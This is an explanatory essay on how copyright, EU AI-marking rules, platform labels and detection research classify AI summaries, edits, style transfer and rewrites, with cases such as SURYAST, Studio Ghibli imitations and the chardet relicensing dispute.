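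| AI summary | Does it infringe copyright? | Does it mislead readers? | Must the provider mark it in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The council voted 6–5 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road pool." | Almost certainly not | No | Yes |
| "Nobody clapped and nobody left. After sixty years of swimming lessons, the Mill Road pool will close, by 6 votes to 5." | Possibly | No | Yes |
| "Councils are closing swimming pools that residents no longer want." | No | Yes | Yes |

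The third summary is the only one that would harm a reader, even though it keeps nothing of the reporter's work and only the second, which stays closest to that work, has any copyright risk. Copyright therefore gives AI companies a reason to move summaries away from the source's wording. Rewording need not change the meaning, but each rewording could drop a qualification such as "in this town" or "by one vote". A company that told its chatbot never to quote would lower its risk in a case like Cohere's but might make its summaries less accurate.

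Marking does not remove this tension, since all three summaries carry the same mark. It also does little for the person who asked for the summary, who knows that a chatbot wrote it. The mark is more useful to someone who later finds the 60 words on a website and might otherwise mistake them for the newspaper's own account.

A system could avoid most of these errors by selecting a few of the article's own sentences instead of writing new ones. The summary could still mislead by omission, but it could not add a pool that the article never mentioned. A provider might argue that the summary needs no mark because the system only selected existing text and generated nothing. But copying the reporter's best sentences is the approach most likely to infringe copyright, and it is what Upham did with Washington's letters.

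## At what point does AI editing become AI generation?

A summary is a different text from the article it condenses. Editing is harder to classify because it ranges from correcting one verb to rewriting every sentence. No law sets a number of changes at which editing becomes generation. Existing rules draw the line in different places, mostly because they measure different things, and a long series of small edits can avoid being classified as generation under several of them.

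### Words and claims

Suppose the reporter's draft of the council article includes this sentence, which has a typo: "The council voted 6–5 on Tuesday to closed the Mill Road pool." It contains four claims: the council decided to close a pool, the vote was 6–5, it took place on Tuesday, and the pool is the one on Mill Road.

A common measure of an edit is the fewest words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the old text into the new one, divided by the length of the longer text. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) call this the edit ratio in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. The table shows the edit ratio and a count of claims for four possible AI edits of the sentence.

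| Edited sentence | Words changed | Claims changed or lost |
|---|---|---|
| "The council voted 6–5 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road pool." | 1 of 12 (8%) | 0 of 4 |
| "The council voted 9–2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road pool." | 2 of 12 (17%) | 1 of 4 |
| "The council voted on Tuesday to repair the Mill Road pool." | 2 of 12 (17%) | 2 of 4 |
| "Mill Road will lose its swimming pool. Councillors backed closure on Tuesday by six votes to five." | 16 of 17 (94%) | 0 of 4 |

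A rule that drew the line at 20% of the words would treat the last version as generated and let through the two that misreport the vote. The last figure is so high partly because the measure counts moved words as changed. That result is defensible for copyright, since the AI picked nearly all the wording of the last version, but it is backwards for readers, who could be misled by the two versions the rule lets through. Counting changed claims would serve readers better, but it would miss a change of tone, and one person could easily divide a sentence into four claims where another finds six.

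Different word-based measures can also give different answers about which of two edits is larger. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates an edit's scope (the share of words it affects) from its intensity (how much those words change on average) and multiplies the two to get the edit's overall size. If an AI system lightly adjusts 320 of the article's 400 words (scope 0.8, intensity 0.2), the size is 0.16. If it rewrites only 80 words, but almost completely (scope 0.2, intensity 0.8), the size is also 0.16. The first edit sounds like copy editing, and the second could be a new final paragraph.

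Their method also gives no score to a deletion, because a deleted word leaves nothing in the edited text. An AI that removed the word "not" from a sentence would therefore seem to have changed nothing. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) used two measures of editing, and one of them also ignores deletions, so an article that has lost half its sentences still counts as unedited.

### A hundred small edits

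Suppose an editor asks a chatbot to slightly improve the 400-word article, then repeats the request on each new version, for 100 rounds in total. Each round replaces eight randomly chosen words, or 2% of the text. After *n* rounds, the expected share of the reporter's words still in place is 0.98ⁿ. About half remain after 34 rounds, and about 13%, or 53 words, remain after 100, although no round changed more than a light copy edit would.

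Meaning can drift in the same way even when few words change. Take the sentence "Residents watched quietly as the council voted to close the pool." Three rounds of editing change "quietly" to "calmly", then "contentedly", then "approvingly". Each word is fairly close to the one before. Only one word in eleven differs from the reporter's sentence, but it now describes a show of support instead of a silent protest.

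If an AI edits a reporter's draft a hundred times, each version can be a minor edit of the one before it, but the last can be a rewrite of the original draft. This is a version of the ancient puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed one at a time. Lawyers can avoid most of the puzzle by deciding which text to compare the final version with.

The European Commission has not settled whether to judge a series of AI edits one at a time or together. Its test for the marking exemption compares the output with the input data, which in a chain of edits is the previous output. Paragraphs 90 to 92 of its Guidelines, which explain the exemption, do not cover a series of edits. A provider often couldn't measure the total change anyway, because the editor may use a different chatbot for each round. The newspaper is better able to, because it has the reporter's draft. When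 it decides whether to label the article, it could compare the published text with the last version that a person wrote.

The exemption may also apply to text that no person wrote. Someone could have one system write an article from a one-line prompt and a second system correct its grammar. The second system's provider could reasonably claim that it only performed standard editing. But its model would probably generate the whole article again, which could remove the first system's watermark. The Commission encourages platforms and distributors to preserve marks, but this does not help if the watermark was already gone when they received the text.

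### Thresholds already in use

Copyright lawyers have long had to decide how much an editor must change to own the copyright in a new edition. American courts require more than a trivial variation, and a large number of trivial changes is not enough. In Grove Press v. Collectors Publication (1967), a publisher had made about 40,000 changes to a Victorian erotic memoir, nearly all of them to punctuation, spelling and typographical errors. The court found that a high-school English student could have made them and denied the publisher a copyright in its edition. A much smaller number of creative revisions might have been enough, because the statute treats editorial revisions as a whole.

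Copyright's originality threshold determines when a human editor becomes an author. It cannot be used to identify when AI editing becomes generation, because American law gives nobody a copyright in the AI's changes, however many there are.

Amazon classifies content by who first created it, without measuring how much it was later edited. KDP's *Content Guidelines*, the rules for Amazon's self-publishing service, require authors to tell the company about AI-generated text, images and translations, but not about AI-assisted work. *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content* (Cader, 2023) reported the distinction when Amazon introduced it in September 2023. A chapter drafted by a chatbot is AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", while a chapter drafted by the author is AI-assisted even if a chatbot then refines every sentence.

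The second chapter could contain more of a machine's wording than the first, and detection software would tend to rate it as more machine-written. When Thai and colleagues tested their detector on AI texts that human experts had edited, the score moved towards "human" for 88.9% of the documents. Still, Amazon's rule has a practical advantage, because authors know who wrote the first draft without counting anything. Under that rule, the hundred small edits never need disclosing if the author wrote the original. The hard case is an author who gives a chatbot rough notes, since turning notes into prose could count as either improving the text or creating it.

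Amazon classes an AI translation as AI-generated even if the author wrote all of the original, because the AI created the text that customers will read. But the European Commission exempts the same translation from marking.

Some academic publishers draw the line by the type of help. Springer Nature does not require authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing, which it defines as improving the readability and style of human-written text and correcting its grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone. The AI may change wording, but it may not do "generative editorial work", and the authors must take responsibility for the final text. Elsevier has a narrower exemption for basic tools that check things like grammar, spelling and references. Other venues expect more disclosure. Following the policy of the machine learning conference ICLR 2027, Bao and colleagues declared that they had used AI to edit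 their manuscript for readability.

Springer Nature's exemption covers improvements to style, whereas in the EU an AI provider can lose its exemption over a change of style. The difference makes some sense. Readers of a physics paper mostly care about its claims, which its named authors vouch for, and many of those authors are writing in a second language. A newspaper's readers may care more about how a story is told.

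The table compares what happens when the AI has the last word and when a person does.

| Rule | What decides | AI rewrites a person's draft | Person rewrites an AI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Who contributed the expression | The person owns what survives of the draft | The person owns any creative changes |
| Amazon | Who created the first version | Probably nothing to disclose | The author must tell Amazon |
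| Springer Nature | The type of help | Declare it, unless it was only copy editing | Declare it |
| EU marking | Change in meaning, style or intent | The provider marks the rewrite | The provider marks the draft, but the mark may not survive |

*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) describes a detection method built on an idea similar to Amazon's. It sorts texts into four classes according to who created them and who edited them. It looks for traces of the creator in a text's logical structure and traces of the editor in the style of short passages. In its developers' tests, it outperformed the 12 methods they compared it with. A tool like this might one day help check what authors tell Amazon, although an author could defeat it by rearranging the argument as well as the sentences.

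### Colouring old films

In the 1980s companies began using computers to add colour to black-and-white films. In 1987 the U.S. Copyright Office decided that some of the coloured versions contained enough new authorship to register. A version qualified only if people had made numerous colour selections from an extensive range and the colours changed the film's overall appearance by more than a trivial amount. The Office ruled out registration for colouring a few frames, improving the colours of a film that already had them, or removing colour.

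The European Commission exempts conversion between black-and-white and colour from marking. If an AI tool chooses a film's colours itself, the colours are guesses, and the colouring would fail the Copyright Office's first condition because no person selected them. An automatically coloured film can therefore have no new copyright in the United States and no mark in the EU.

American film law once took a third approach. The National Film Preservation Act of 1988 set up a registry of important American films and required anyone who distributed a coloured version of one to disclose on a label that the original director, screenwriter and other creators had not taken part in the change. A studio could therefore own a copyright in the colours and still have to tell viewers that the director had not taken part in adding them.

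The Commission also lists filling in pixels to fit a different picture shape among the edits that fall within the EU exemption, so an AI can invent scenery as well as colour. If a newspaper's website needs a wide version of a square photograph of the mayor outside the pool, an AI system can add a strip of empty street on each side. This is harmless if the street was empty, but if protesters were standing just outside the frame, the wide version gives the false impression that nobody came, although the system removed nobody from the picture.

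### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started labelling pictures "Made with AI" in May 2024. It relied partly on metadata, information that cameras and editing software store inside an image file. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on one of his pictures and suspected that his software's cropping tool had triggered it. Others reported that removing a speck with Photoshop's generative tool could trigger the label, while removing it with an older tool did not.

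Meta's "Made with AI" label in effect applied to any use of an AI tool, however small the change. In July 2024 Meta replaced it with "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. In September 2024 it moved the label into a menu for pictures that AI had only edited, but kept it visible on pictures it detected as AI-generated. The new wording is less likely to be wrong, mainly because it conveys so little. Displaying the label differently for edited and generated pictures is more informative, but still depends on what the editing software recorded.

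Other platforms draw the line differently. Since March 2024 YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic content that they have meaningfully altered or synthesised, but not edits such as beauty filters and colour adjustment. A creator who removes a speck therefore has nothing to disclose, whatever the tool. This is closer to the Commission's approach, and it relies on creators being honest about their own edits. In 2025 Pinterest introduced the label "AI modified" for pictures that AI had either generated or changed. Pinterest therefore doesn't have to distinguish between the two, but the label does not describe a picture made entirely from a prompt well.

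### What detectors can find

Many detectors handle light editing badly. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five AI models polish each of 300 human-written texts in eleven ways, from "extremely minor" changes to a request to alter 75% of the words, and then ran a dozen detectors on the results. One detector, GLTR, flagged about 7% of the untouched texts as AI-written, and 41% after GPT-4o had made extremely minor changes. Another flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of texts with major polishing, so its results barely distinguished the two.

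On average, the detectors flagged 46% of the texts that Llama 2 had polished, but only 23% of those polished by the newer DeepSeek-V3. Saha and Feizi suggest that newer models write more like people. Llama 2 may also have changed more than it was told to. The researchers discarded versions whose meaning differed too much from the original, which removed 39% of Llama 2's versions and 11% of DeepSeek's.

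Newer tools are designed to estimate how much an AI has edited a text. Thai and colleagues trained EditLens on human texts, AI-edited versions of them, and AI-written texts modelled on them. It sorted 90.2% of new texts into the correct class, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for Pangram, both commercial detectors. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with Pangram, whose detector was used in Russell and colleagues' newspaper study, so they have an interest in the result, although EditLens also outperformed their own company's product.

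The EditLens paper also ran texts through nine standard commands in the writing tool Grammarly. EditLens scored "Fix any mistakes" as the lightest edit, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" as the heaviest. These scores fit the Commission's lists fairly well, since the lists exempt corrections and require a mark on summaries.

It is less clear whether editing is just a milder form of generation. Shan and colleagues compared 273,420 AI-edited texts with human and AI-generated ones on 14 features of style. The generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones, with words used more evenly. Editing made vocabulary only slightly more varied and word use less even. Given one edited and one generated text, a simple program using these features could tell which was which 98% of the time. Given one edited and one human text, it could do so 80% of the time, where guessing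 would give 50%. A version of EditLens scored 85% on the first comparison and 97% on the second.

On these features, an edited text stays close to its human source and does not move steadily towards machine writing. By contrast, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the more heavily an AI had edited a human text, the closer a language model's internal representation of that text was to its representation of machine writing. Both findings can be true because they concern different properties of a text. But the first is an argument for treating editing as a separate category, while the second would suit a sliding scale of AI involvement.

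Detection does not always improve as AI rewrites more of a text. In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI models edit each of 15,722 human documents eight times in a row, raising the share of rewritten sentences from 15% to 100%. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to identify the rewritten sentences in student essays and scored it out of 100 on how many it found and how often it was right. Its score rose from 9.5 when AI had rewritten 15% of the sentences to 71.5 at 40%, then fell to 53.6 at 50% and was 57.9 at 100%.

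The drop at 50% came when the models had to compress sentences. Compression was generally harder to detect than expansion for the same amount of editing. The drop was smaller when each version was edited directly from the original, so accumulated edits explain part of it. The difficulty of detecting compression is a problem for regulators, because compression is the edit most like summarising, which the Commission wants marked.

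These studies also disagree about what counts as AI text. Bsharat and colleagues label a sentence as AI-edited whenever a model has rewritten it. Thai and colleagues measure how far the edited text has moved from the original in meaning. They treat a distance below 0.03 as fully human and one above 0.15 as fully AI-generated, and they chose the lower limit by looking at examples. A lightly polished sentence could therefore be labelled AI-edited in the first dataset and fully human in the second. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers have no shared understanding of which uses of AI text are harmful, and often set their own criteria without explaining them. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the person's share of the work instead of the machine's, which is closer to what a copyright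 office needs to know.

Relying on even a good detector would be risky. Shan and colleagues found that EditLens caught 91% of AI-edited texts at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of human ones. If a publisher received 1,000 manuscripts and AI had edited 100 of them, the detector would correctly flag 91 and wrongly flag 45, so a third of the flagged authors would not have used AI. Bao and colleagues warn against using such a tool as the sole basis for accusing anyone, although theirs seems good at ignoring human revision. Its average score on 86 sets of essays was about 0.011 both before and after people revised them, and 0.594 after an AI did.

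Detectors like these analyze the finished text without the original. A good one might well detect that a machine had polished the council article, and even identify which words it had changed, but it could not show that the vote was 6–5 rather than 9–2.

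## How should style transfer and AI rewriting be classified?

Style transfer combines two sources, whereas an editing tool changes one work. It takes the subject and layout from a content source, such as a photograph, and the look from a style source, such as a painting. Copyright usually protects the content source but not the style, so a restyled picture can be a derivative work of a photograph that nobody recognises, while the artist whose look made it popular has no claim. AI rewriting of articles and software also keeps the substance and replaces the expression, so it raises a similar question about how much of the source survives.

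### How style transfer works

The original method, from 2015, uses a neural network that developers trained to recognise objects. The network's deeper layers respond to what a picture shows and where. To measure style, the software records which visual features tend to occur together anywhere in the picture, such as yellow with short curved strokes. This captures colour and texture but not position. The software then adjusts a new image to make this sum as small as possible:

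α × (difference in content from the photograph) + β × (difference in style from the painting)

Raising β relative to α gives a result with more of the painting's look and less of the photograph's detail. Later systems are faster. One network condenses the painting's style into a list of numbers, and a second network redraws the photograph to match. The user can also set a strength *w* between 0 and 1, and the system then uses

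(1 − w) × (the photograph's own style numbers) + w × (the painting's style numbers).

At *w* = 0.25, the result is a quarter of the way from the photograph's style to the painting's.

Many people now upload a photograph to a chatbot and ask for "the style of a 1930s travel poster". The model produces that style from what its weights retain from many training pictures with similar descriptions. The photograph is the only image in the input, so the result is a transformation of the photograph and not of any poster. If the user also uploads a poster as a reference, the output may copy the poster's figures as well as its look.

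Text works the same way. Asked to rewrite the council article in a novelist's style, a language model receives the article and the novelist's name:

- Reporter: "Nobody in the public seats clapped, and nobody left."
- AI version: "They sat in the public seats and no one clapped and no one left, and outside it went on raining."

The first half keeps the reporter's observation, but the rain is not in the article. A style can require details that the source does not contain, so restyling a news report can make it less accurate even when the user wanted only a change of tone.

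The table shows who could object to different restyled pictures under American copyright law, leaving fair use aside.

| Content source | Style source | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| A resident's own photograph | Van Gogh | Nobody |
| A newspaper's photograph | Van Gogh | The newspaper, if enough of its composition survives |
| A resident's own photograph | A living illustrator, named in the prompt | Nobody, unless the output copies a particular picture |
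| A resident's own photograph | The illustrator's poster, uploaded as a reference | The illustrator, because uploading the poster copies it and the output may copy its figures |

### SURYAST

Ankit Sahni, an Indian lawyer, photographed a sunset over a building and gave the picture to an app called RAGHAV. He chose Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style image and picked a number for the strength of the effect. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, he has applied to register the result, *SURYAST*, in several countries and describes the applications as legal test cases.

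Sahni's American application, filed in December 2021, named RAGHAV as a co-author. The U.S. Copyright Office refused it twice, and its Review Board upheld the refusal on 11 December 2023 in *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023). Sahni later argued that RAGHAV was only an assistive tool, which applied colours and shapes as Photoshop would. The Board found that this contradicted his earlier explanation that the app generates a new image from features it learns from both pictures. It added that even if RAGHAV were a filter, choosing one number for its strength would be too trivial to count as authorship.

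Sahni also said he had contributed the sunset, the clouds, the outline of the building, a sky filling the upper two thirds, and the Van Gogh style. The Board answered that RAGHAV had determined whether these elements appeared, where they went, and what colours they had. It treated his choice of photograph and painting as an idea for a picture, which copyright does not protect.

This part of the reasoning is hard to accept in full, because developers design style transfer to keep the content of the photograph, so the building's place in *SURYAST* presumably depended on where Sahni had stood with his camera. The Board's better argument was that the photograph was a separate, earlier work, and a registration for a derivative work covers only what is new in it. The new material was the brush strokes and colours, which came from the app.

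Sahni tried to avoid this by arguing that the photograph was just an early stage of *SURYAST*, like a painter's sketch, and that the two pictures were not substantially similar. The Board told him he could apply to register the photograph separately. If somebody sold posters of *SURYAST*, Sahni might still be able to sue over the parts of the photograph's composition that remained visible, though his argument that the pictures were not substantially similar would not help him.

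Sahni's company sued the Office in California on 8 May 2026. Its complaint says that his photograph supplied "the baseline creative elements" of the picture, according to PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026). IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that his facts may be stronger than Jason Allen's, because Allen started from prompts and Sahni started from his own photograph. It also says it is unclear what the Office would ask Sahni to disclaim. In principle he would disclaim whatever RAGHAV added, but that would be difficult to separate from the photograph in a picture made entirely of new brush strokes. Sahni is arguing that the Office acted arbitrarily, so if he wins, the court might only order it to reconsider his case.

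Canada registered *SURYAST* in December 2021 with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors, but the registration is weak evidence of Canadian law because the system issues certificates automatically, without checking who the author is. In July 2024 CIPPIC asked the Federal Court to cancel or correct the entry. It argues that Sahni contributed only an idea, and that software cannot exercise the skill and judgement that Canadian law requires. Sahni replies that he exercised both when he took the photograph, and that the Canadian statute already recognises non-human "makers" of films. Music Publishers Canada (2026), an intervener in the case, told the court in July 2026 that only humans can be authors but that judges should assess uses of AI case by case.

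India also registered the picture, listing both co-authors. Its copyright office later sent Sahni a withdrawal notice and asked about the app's legal status, according to Managing IP's *Indian Copyright Office issues withdrawal notice to AI co-author*. But the work was still on the register when Chawla (2023) wrote *Ankit Sahni's AI "Co-authored" Artwork Denied Registration by US*. No court in the three countries is known to have ruled on the picture.

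### Studio Ghibli and the limits of style

Van Gogh died in 1890, so no one could object to the use of his style in *SURYAST*. In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, and people filled social media with family snapshots, memes and news photographs redrawn to look like the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese studio that made *Spirited Away*. OpenAI blocked requests for the style of an individual living artist but allowed the styles of studios. That distinction was awkward for Ghibli, because the studio's look owes so much to its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who is still alive.

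Soft colours, round faces and painted skies are elements of style, which copyright generally does not protect. A family that restyled its own snapshot therefore probably needed no permission. Somebody who restyled a famous news photograph may have infringed the photographer's copyright, because the poses and composition usually remain in the new image. Studio Ghibli would have a claim if the picture included one of its characters, such as Totoro.

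Film companies have accordingly sued over characters. Disney sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 and the Chinese company MiniMax that September. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) calls these the first significant AI cases from major film studios. Another case is closer to the border between style and protected expression. Alcon Entertainment, which owns the rights to *Blade Runner 2049*, sued Tesla and Elon Musk over an AI-generated image that Musk displayed for 11 seconds at a Tesla event while talking about *Blade Runner*. Many films share the style of an orange haze over a ruined city, but a lone figure in a long coat looking out over it is closer to a particular scene. Judge George Wu let the case continue in February 2026, and Reason (2026) expects his decision to make such suits harder to dismiss early.

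EU law sometimes allows people to borrow protected elements of a work for caricature, parody or pastiche. The second Pelham judgment, about a two-second sample of a Kraftwerk track, held that a pastiche evokes an earlier work, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its protected elements in a recognisable creative dialogue with it. Someone who used an AI system would not have to prove what they intended, because the test is what a person who knows the earlier work can recognise.

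A Ghibli-style family portrait does not need the exception because it copies only a style. The exception matters for a picture that includes Totoro. If a user has an AI redraw Totoro as a Van Gogh painting, the result has a fair chance of qualifying because it looks clearly different and viewers would recognize the reference. If the AI adds a faithful Totoro to a snapshot of the garden, the difference is much harder to see. When a vague prompt happens to produce a protected character, it is doubtful that the output is in dialogue with anything.

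### A test based on reliance

Critics of the rule that anyone may imitate a style argue that buyers often pay for style, so AI imitations can replace an artist's work without infringing anything. Defenders reply that nobody could define a right in style precisely, and that such a right would let early artists control whole genres. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, a paper by two economists, describes both positions and proposes a new test. Under this test, which does not measure similarity, an output would infringe a work if the AI could not have generated the output without that work in its training data.

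In one model, works are points in space and an AI system is a rule that determines which new points it can reach from the existing ones. In a simplified version, the works lie on a line and the system can make anything between the lowest and the highest. If the training data contains works at 1, 2, 3 and 10, the system can make anything from 1 to 10.

- Without the work at 10, it could reach only 3. Every output above 3 therefore infringes that work, even one at 6, which is not very close to it.
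- Without the work at 1, it could make nothing below 2, so outputs below 2 infringe that work.
- Outputs from 2 to 3 infringe nothing, because the system could make them without any one of the four works. This includes an exact copy of the work at 2.

The test favours unusual works and gives little protection to typical ones. The economists prove that if extremely unusual works are rare enough, the share of outputs that don't infringe approaches 100% as the training data grows. If such works keep appearing more often, some outputs may always infringe.

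The test would probably not help Studio Ghibli much. It removes one work at a time, and the studio has made more than twenty feature films. A model trained without *Spirited Away* could still learn the style from the others and from fan imitations. Judges would have to treat the studio's whole output as a single work to reach a different result. The test also concerns training data, so it would not cover a painting that a user uploads as a style reference, as Sahni did. Proving a case could also be expensive, because it is hard to retrain a large model without one particular film.

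### How transparency law treats style

In the EU, an AI edit that changes only style can fall outside the marking exemption, because the Commission's definition of standard editing excludes changes to "meaning, style or intent". Such an edit may therefore have to be marked to show that AI was used, even though copyright does not protect style.

The deep-fake rules depend instead on what viewers could believe, so they don't cover a historical photograph that has been turned into a cartoon. Other changes of style can make a picture more misleading. Suppose a newspaper has an AI turn a colour photograph of this year's pool protest into a grainy black-and-white picture that looks like it dates from the 1960s. Conversion to black and white is on the list of changes exempt from marking, though the added grain may not be. But readers could easily believe that the town had protested sixty years ago,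 so the newspaper would be wise to label the picture.

The European Commission lists rightsholders and other creators among those who should benefit from marking. An illustrator who finds a poster in her style could check its mark and learn that an AI made it, but the mark would not have to show whether anyone used her name in the prompt.

### AI paraphrase

As with the summaries in the Cohere case, paraphrasing a text may not be enough to avoid infringement, because an AI that rewrites the council article sentence by sentence keeps the reporter's structure.

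A more careful copier could use two systems. The first extracts a list of facts from the article, such as the pool, the date, the vote, and the years of swimming lessons. The second writes an article from the list and never receives the reporter's sentences. If the list contains only facts in a neutral order, the new article probably infringes nothing. It is also hard to classify, because the second system changed no existing article but the whole process began with one.

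In the EU the finished article would need a mark, though the extracted list might not. The reporter who sat through the meeting would have no copyright claim to either.

### The chardet dispute

Software companies have long used a similar method called a clean room. One team studies the old program and writes a specification. A second team, which has never seen the old code, writes a new program from the specification. In 2026, an AI rewrite of a small but very popular program started an argument about whether AI can take the second team's place.

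Chardet is a library of reusable code that guesses how a text file encodes its characters. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006, adapting code from Mozilla, and released it under the LGPL, a "copyleft" licence that lets anyone use and change the software but requires modified versions to keep the same licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012 and wanted it in Python's standard library, which the LGPL prevented. Blanchard explains in *chardet rewrite controversy* that he gave Anthropic's Claude a list of requirements and an empty repository, told it not to use LGPL code, and had a new version in five days. He released it under the same name on 2 March 2026, with the permissive MIT licence.

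Two days later Pilgrim objected that nobody had the right to change the licence. He argued that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code, so "this is not a 'clean room' implementation", and that using a code generator gave them no extra rights. He was right about the exposure, since Blanchard had worked on the old code for over a decade and Claude could describe its design from memory in detail, though with mistakes. Blanchard's transcripts also show that Claude read several old files, some on his instructions. The largest was a 567-line file written mostly by Blanchard. Claude's subagents opened it without being told to, after Claude had finished the part that detects encodings.

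Blanchard replies that the new code copies nothing that copyright protects. He ran a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and formatting, and it found the new version at most 1.3% similar to the previous release, whereas most earlier releases were more than 80% similar to the one before. The matches were routine code, such as the lines that load other modules. A second tool compared individual files and scored highest, at 59%, on a three-line file that only starts the program.

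A low similarity score does not settle whether the new code derives from the old. In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) notes that an AI translation of chardet into the programming language Lisp would also score low, yet most people would agree that it derived from the original. The same is true of a Spanish edition of a novel. The design is therefore more important evidence. Old versions ran dozens of detectors side by side and chose the result with the highest confidence, while the new version passes each file through twelve steps that gradually rule encodings out. Blanchard says that independently written detectors from Google and others use similar techniques, which suggests that the techniques follow from the problem rather than from Pilgrim's work.

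| Rewritten work | Wording or code | Design | Facts or function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council article, paraphrased sentence by sentence | Replaced | Kept | Kept |
| Council article, rewritten from a list of facts | Replaced | Replaced | Kept |
| Chardet, translated into Lisp | Replaced | Kept | Kept |
| Chardet 7 | Replaced | Largely replaced | Kept |

On this evidence, Blanchard probably has the better copyright argument. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use that licence (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *The Chardet Controversy*, a commentary on open-source licensing, Meeker (2026) also thinks Blanchard is probably right about copyright, but she sees reusing the name as a possible misstep because people could confuse the new program with the old one. Pilgrim's objection is about reliance, and it would fit the economists' test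 better than current American law. Under that law, he would have to show that protected expression reached the new version. No court had ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite of this kind when Blanchard published his account.

Blanchard later moved chardet's code to 0BSD, a licence with almost no conditions, partly to avoid the question of whether anyone can own code that an AI wrote. The EU's marking duty does not cover source code, but users can still find out that an AI was involved because chardet's release notes credit the rewrite to "Dan Blanchard via Claude".

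Critics called the project a way to strip the licence from any open-source program. Blanchard accepts that the concern is legitimate, because rewrites that once took a team months now take one person a few days. The same concern applies to commercial software. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes a developer who reportedly used Claude to help recreate seven Adobe applications. That project calls its versions clean-room work, but nobody outside it knows how much of the code Claude wrote.

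Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple computers, moved its code from the MIT licence to the stricter GPL in November 2026 in response to AI-assisted "license laundering". The GPL will help against people who use an AI to disguise copied code, but it cannot stop a rewrite that keeps only what the program does, because open-source licences rely on copyright, which does not protect a program's function.

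## Can a duty to credit the source survive an AI transformation?

The AI Act may require a newspaper to label the Spanish version of the council article "translated with AI", but it never requires anyone to credit the original article or its reporter. Duties to name a source come from copyright law, from licences and, in the UK, from the competition regulator. Most of them depend on copyright in the original, so they survive a translation but usually don't apply to a summary that takes only the facts.

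### What the EU mark leaves out

The European Commission says in paragraph 94 of its Guidelines that marking concerns how content came about, not who created it. Paragraph 54 lists verifying the "origin" of content among the aims of marking, but under paragraph 75 a detection tool only has to report whether AI generated or manipulated the item. "Origin" therefore means little more than that, and providers need not record an item's sources.

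Paragraph 94 may even discourage providers from including names. It states that, for data protection reasons, providers should not process information about the content's creator to mark the content. The Commission was probably thinking of the person who types the prompt, but "creator" describes Pike at least as well. A provider that wants to put her name in the file would be safer relying on another reason, such as a licence that requires credit.

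### Moral rights

Article 6bis of the Berne Convention lets authors claim authorship of their work and object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation. These "moral rights" continue after an author sells the copyright. The Convention also requires people who quote a work without permission to mention the source, and the author if the source names one.

Under section 77 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a novelist whose book is translated can insist on being credited as the author of the original. The novelist must first assert this right, which is why many British books include a line asserting it. The right also applies to any substantial part of a work, so a summary that copies that much of a novel should name the novelist. It would not cover Pike, because it excludes work written to report current events.

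The same Act gives authors a right to object to derogatory treatment of their work, but its definition of "treatment" excludes translations. A British novelist can demand a credit on a bad AI translation but can't use this right to object to its quality. The novelist's main protection is the right to authorise translations, because they can refuse permission unless the publisher promises a human review.

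The United States limits its statutory moral rights to certain works of visual art, such as paintings and signed prints in editions of 200 or fewer. The Supreme Court held in Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox (2003) that trademark law did not require a company to credit the makers of an old television series about the Second World War, which the company had repackaged and sold as its own after the copyright expired.

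### Licences that require credit

American authors can still require credit as a condition of using their work, and Creative Commons publishes standard licences for this. Under its BY 4.0 licence, anyone who shares a work, changed or unchanged, must keep the creator's name and copyright notice if the owner supplied them, link to the work and the licence where practicable, and indicate any changes. Wikipedia uses BY-SA 4.0, which has the same credit rules and also requires people to license adaptations on the same terms.

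Suppose Wikipedia has an article on the Mill Road pool and a travel site publishes an AI translation of it. The site could meet its duty to credit the source with a single line: "Translated into Spanish from 'Mill Road pool', English Wikipedia, CC BY-SA 4.0", with links to the article and the licence. Under Wikipedia's terms, a link can replace a list of names because each article has a history page that lists its editors. The line doesn't have to mention AI, since the licence treats any translation as a change, whether a machine or a person made it.

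If the site publishes a 60-word AI summary instead, it may not need a credit. The licence adds no conditions to uses that the law already allows without permission. A summary that gives the pool's opening date, its length and the result of the vote takes only facts, and Wikipedia articles consist mostly of facts. In the United States, a summary that qualifies as fair use is also free of the duty. A summary that follows the article's selection and order closely enough to need permission would still need the credit, but a site owner will rarely know whether an AI summary is that close.

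A site that breaks the conditions loses the licence automatically. It gets the licence back if it fixes the problem within 30 days of discovering it, although the owner can still claim for the earlier breach.

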